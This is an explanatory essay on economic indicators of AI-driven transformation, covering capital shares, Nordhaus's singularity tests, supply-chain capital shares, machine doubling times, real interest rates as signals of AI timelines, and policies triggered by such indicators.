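Energy use is a poor measure of what people get from the energy. An AI-designed drug that prevents dementia would barely change energy use, while a wasteful data centre would raise it. Recorded energy use also depends on accounting conventions. A coal power station burns roughly three joules of coal for each joule of electricity, so replacing it with solar panels can cut recorded energy use even if the panels supply the same amount of electricity.

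### The capital share and Nordhaus's tests

The capital share is the fraction of income that goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and other assets rather than to workers. It needs no price index either, because it divides one dollar amount by another from the same year. In Trammell's example of a fully automated economy with a slow-growing new good, GDP growth falls to 1.5 percent a year, but nearly all income would go to capital. Trammell and Korinek find that automating all production would robustly lower labour's share of income.

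In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), William Nordhaus proposed six tests for an approaching "economic singularity", a point after which information technology makes growth rise rapidly and keep accelerating. One of the tests uses the capital share, the fraction of income that goes to owners of capital. He wanted economists to be able to update the tests as new data arrived.

Nordhaus's central question is how easily information can replace other inputs. The cost of a standard computation fell 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014, but production also needs labour, energy and materials. Growth accelerates if firms can easily substitute computing for these; otherwise, cheaper computing eventually stops mattering. Economist Robin Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation by Nordhaus in which the elasticity of substitution between labour and information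 capital is 1.25 and capital becomes 10 percent more effective each year. Capital's share rises and growth speeds up, although the pace of innovation never changes.

The Stanford lab kept three of Nordhaus's six tests for its tracker.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Stanford's decision |
|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Dropped, because current estimates are hard to maintain and interpret |
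| Productivity growth rises | Kept |
| Capital's share of income rises | Kept |
| Capital rises relative to output, at an accelerating rate | Dropped, because the ratio could eventually fall |
| Information technology makes up more of the capital stock | Kept |
| More productivity growth is missing from official accounts | Dropped for now, because nobody publishes regular estimates |

The robot economy shows why the capital-to-output ratio is ambiguous. In that economy, a robot produces two robots' worth of goods a year, so the capital stock equals half a year's output. The US capital stock is now worth more than two and a half years' output. The ratio might rise early in an AI boom as capital piles up, but full automation could then push it far below its present level.

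Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, and Hanson reports that four of the six measures moved opposite to the direction the theory predicts. Trammell updated the tests and added some similar measures. In his 2025 interview with Epoch AI, he said they were as flat as when Nordhaus first plotted them. The Stanford tracker, which Trammell runs with Erik Brynjolfsson and Connacher Murphy, shows more mixed results for July 2026.

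| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share; software and R&D as a share of private business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing and related equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and total energy use; two network-adjusted capital shares |

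A series can earn a "strong" rating just by continuing to rise at its old pace. The lab fits a trend to each series up to 2019, then simulates how the series would have varied if the trend had gone flat in 2010. The lab counts a current value above 95 percent of the simulations as strong evidence, and one above 80 percent as mild. It describes both of its strong indicators as continuing long-running upward trends. Even if all 12 series had gone flat as the simulations assume, two or three would, on average, rate mild or strong by chance.

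The lab itself sees no decisive evidence of transformation. Federal Reserve staff (2026) also found only limited signs of broad transformation in output and employment data.

Trammell compares these tests to forecasting the weather by looking out of the window to see if it is raining. They would show an industrial transformation while it was under way, but they could all stay flat if AI first improved itself inside a few laboratories and affected the rest of the economy later. The capital share can also rise without automation, for example when companies gain market power and raise their prices.

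### Following a dollar through the supply chain

The network-adjusted capital share is the fraction of a good's price that goes to owners of capital, counting every stage of production. It might give earlier warning because it can show automation in one industry before it spreads to others.

Trammell explains the network-adjusted capital share with a $5 cup of coffee. Suppose the coffee shop pays $1 to its staff, keeps $1 for its owners and spends $3 on beans, cups and electricity. That $3 also ends up with workers and owners, at the shop's suppliers and at the firms that supply them. If every firm divided its revenue as the shop does, owners would receive $1 from the shop, $0.60 from its suppliers, $0.36 from their suppliers, and so on, for a total of $2.50. The network-adjusted capital share would then be 50 percent.

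Real supply chains run in circles, because chip makers need machines and machine makers need chips. Economists handle this with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. For each industry:

total capital share = its own capital share + sum over suppliers of (fraction of revenue paid to the supplier × the supplier's total capital share)

Suppose chip makers pay 50 percent of revenue to owners, 20 percent to workers and 30 percent for machines. Machine makers pay 30 percent to owners, 30 percent to workers and 40 percent for chips. If c is the total share of chip revenue that goes to owners, directly or through suppliers, and m is the same share for machines, then c = 0.5 + 0.3m and m = 0.3 + 0.4c. This gives about 67 percent for chips and 57 percent for machines. Economists solve the same kind of equations for dozens of industries at once by inverting a matrix.

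If the share for a good reached 100 percent, none of the money spent on it would pay for human work, and machines could go on making it if everyone died. Trammell points out that full automation of some goods would matter well before the whole economy was automated. Self-replicating drones could change warfare, and a dictator with self-replicating police robots would no longer need the population's support to suppress it. Full automation of chip production could also start the automation of everything else.

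Trammell calculated these shares for American goods in 2025 and found them flat, with semiconductors at about 50 percent. In the Stanford figures for 2026, the share for electronics is also flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any industry is below its peak earlier this century.

These figures are coarse, and the detailed tables that separate semiconductors from other electronics appear only every five years. American data could also miss automation that other countries have already achieved, so Trammell suggests looking at Japan, where many sectors use more machines.

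Profit margins can also distort the capital share. If a chip costs $10,000 to make, half of it for labour, and sells at cost, its capital share is 50 percent. If the designer raises the price to $40,000, the share rises to 87.5 percent, although the factory employs as many people as before. Even a true share of 99 percent would not mean that machines could run the factory without people, because the last 1 percent might pay for a technician it cannot run without.

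### How long the machines take to double

The time it takes for the stock of robots or chips to double is a more direct test of the growth argument. In the AK model, for example, the number of robots grows by 30 percent a year, so it doubles every 2.6 years.

Measuring the potential speed of growth requires knowing what each industry needs to expand. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses input-output tables and actual building times to estimate how fast an automated industrial base could grow. It gives each industry its own construction delay, with extra time for industries such as semiconductors, whose plants take long to commission. It assumes that AGI would remove regulatory delays and cut building times to the fastest yet achieved.

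Delays matter more the faster machines can reproduce. Suppose all output goes into new machines, and each takes a year to start working.

| Doubling time with no delay | Doubling time with a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| 17 months | 24 months |
| 4 months | 10 months |

In the second row, machines become four times as productive but the doubling time with the delay falls by only about 60 percent.

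Actual growth is easier to observe but harder to interpret. American investment in computing equipment has nearly tripled since 2023, doubling about every two years. But people built that equipment, and investment in one industry can grow quickly for a while by drawing money from others, so the increase may not be a sign that machines are reproducing. The measure also needs a common unit, and counting chips ignores that newer ones are faster. There is also no agreed way to add a warehouse robot to a surgical one.

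### Real interest rates

Financial markets could react before any machines are built. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zach Mazlish argue that if traders expected transformative AI within about 30 years, long-term interest rates, after inflation, would be high. People have little reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or expect AI to kill everyone, so lenders would need a high return in either case. Halperin sets out the argument in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*.

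Share prices are harder to interpret. AI that caused a catastrophe would destroy companies, while AI that went well might benefit firms not listed on the stock market, or governments might take over the most valuable companies. Higher interest rates would also reduce the present value of future profits. Wages would fall only once machines could do the work, so they would give little warning.

The size of the effect depends on how sure traders are. In a simple model where wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption and people discount future wellbeing by 1 percent a year, the real interest rate is about 1 percent plus the growth rate, or 3 percent when growth is 2 percent. Traders might think, for example, that growth could jump to 30 percent in ten years and stay there for the next twenty.

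| Chance that traders give to the boom | Real interest rate on a 30-year loan |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 percent |
| 10 percent | 3.3 percent |
| 50 percent | 5.3 percent |
| 90 percent | 10.6 percent |
| 100 percent | 21.7 percent |

Explosive growth would make people so rich that a dollar repaid during the boom would be worth almost nothing to them. A 10 percent chance of the boom therefore makes a 30-year loan worth about 10 percent less, which adds only a third of a percentage point to its annual interest rate. A risk of extinction has a similar effect on rates. Ordinary interest rates are good evidence that traders do not confidently expect explosive growth, but weak evidence against their giving it a one in ten chance.

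In several decades of data from about 60 countries, Halperin and his colleagues found that countries with faster growth tended to have higher real interest rates. Real rates in rich countries were negative around 2020 and rose by two to three percentage points over the next four years. Halperin thinks the rise was probably due to central banks fighting inflation. By July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated the ten-year American rate as mild evidence of transformation, up from neutral in an earlier version of its tracker.

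Traders may lack information about AGI, especially if governments develop it in secret. Halperin gives a counterexample from the 1950s. Armen Alchian, an economist at the American defence research institute RAND, worked out from the share prices of metal producers that lithium went into the hydrogen bomb. His superiors made him burn his paper. But Halperin acknowledges that markets correct long-term errors slowly, because a trader who bets on an event 20 years away has to tie up money until then.

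New goods raise a deeper objection, which Halperin considers one of the best against his argument. People might save more if they expected to buy life extension later, and this would push interest rates down. In Trammell's two-good economy, each additional unit of good 2 always adds the same amount of wellbeing, so people don't mind waiting for it, and the real interest rate would stay at 1 percent through 14 years of 30 percent growth.

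Halperin replies that historical growth also brought new goods, yet fast growth and high interest rates went together. He adds that people whose incomes rise 30 percent a year could probably afford life extension without saving for it. The reply is persuasive for a moderate speed-up of growth, but the historical data contain nothing like the arrival of life extension. High rates would therefore be better evidence that a boom is coming than low rates would be that it is not.

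### Growth in the value of life

The VSL is the best of these measures for judging whether people are becoming better off. Trammell and Jones's estimate of lifetime wellbeing includes the value of medicine, free goods and anything else that makes life worth living. It also depends on people's expectations. If they came to believe that AI would probably kill them within 20 years, the wellbeing they expected from the rest of their lives would fall, even as GDP rose.

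A measure based on the value of a statistical life (VSL) is a poor way to track a fast transition. The results depend heavily on the choice of interest rate, and researchers need large samples of workers in dangerous jobs to estimate the VSL. If AI replaced those workers, the most common source of data would disappear.

### The case for keeping GDP

GDP is a common unit that statistical offices calculate by similar rules, and none of the other measures covers as much over as long a period.

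GDP is also correlated with most things that people value. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that people in countries with higher real GDP per person tend to live longer, get more education, have more leisure and report greater satisfaction with their lives. Fewer of their infants die. The Human Development Index, the United Nations' broader alternative, ranks countries much as GDP does. A study of European regions between 2008 and 2019 found a similar pattern within countries, linking higher GDP per person with longer lives.

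Some of this agreement with GDP is automatic, because the Human Development Index includes income. Agreement across today's countries also can't show which possible future would be better. Still, a replacement for GDP that ranked today's countries very differently would need a good explanation.

Trammell's own, more unusual defence of GDP is that its growth might show how fast life seems to be changing, if the share of spending on a good is a fair guide to the share of attention people give it. Computers that double in speed each year transform daily life while people are preoccupied with them, but hardly matter once people have moved on to something else. Path dependence is then no longer a fault, because the stages an economy passes through do affect how fast change feels. But people can spend hours a day on free services, so the link between spending and attention is already loose, and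 free AI would loosen it further.

### Policies that start when an indicator crosses a line

The choice of measure matters most when a law depends on it. Trammell expects that an AI boom could move much faster than legislatures, so governments may need to decide in advance how they will respond to certain events. Such advance decisions could also help opponents compromise. Some people want a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because they expect AI to destroy wages. Others think it would be a mistake to start one while people still have jobs. Both might accept a law that starts payments only if the capital share passes 80 percent. Similarly, people who worry about dangerous AI and people who worry about premature regulation might agree on rules that take effect once AI reaches a certain level of capability.

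GDP would be a dangerous trigger for such policies. In Trammell's two-good economy, growth falls from 30 percent a year to 1.5 percent after the first 14 years, although machines can still do all the work. A basic income paid only while growth stayed above 20 percent would then stop. Even with ordinary growth, a first estimate can fall below a threshold that the revised figure crosses.

A basic income triggered by a rising capital share could also start at the wrong time. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that a falling labour share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them, up to a point that depends on capital per worker. For example, if labour's share falls from 60 to 50 percent while output per worker rises 30 percent, average pay still rises about 8 percent.

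The mistake could be very large. Suppose labour receives 53 percent of income, as in the latest American figures, and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25, as in Nordhaus's simulation. If capital improves until its share reaches 80 percent, output per worker will have risen about 130-fold and wages about 49-fold. A basic income triggered at that share to protect people from falling wages would begin when workers were richer than ever. With full automation, however, Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise or fall, so workers could also be destitute when capital's share reached 80 percent.

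A basic income meant to protect people from falling wages would therefore be better tied to wages, or to total income from work, which would also reflect mass unemployment. Those figures lag behind the technology, but a government could prepare the payments as soon as the capital share or interest rates rose sharply, and start them only when pay fell. Wages would be useless for rules on self-replicating weapons, because an army could automate its drone supply chain while everyone else kept their jobs. A network-adjusted capital share for drones would track the danger much more closely, provided that statisticians published it more often than every five years.
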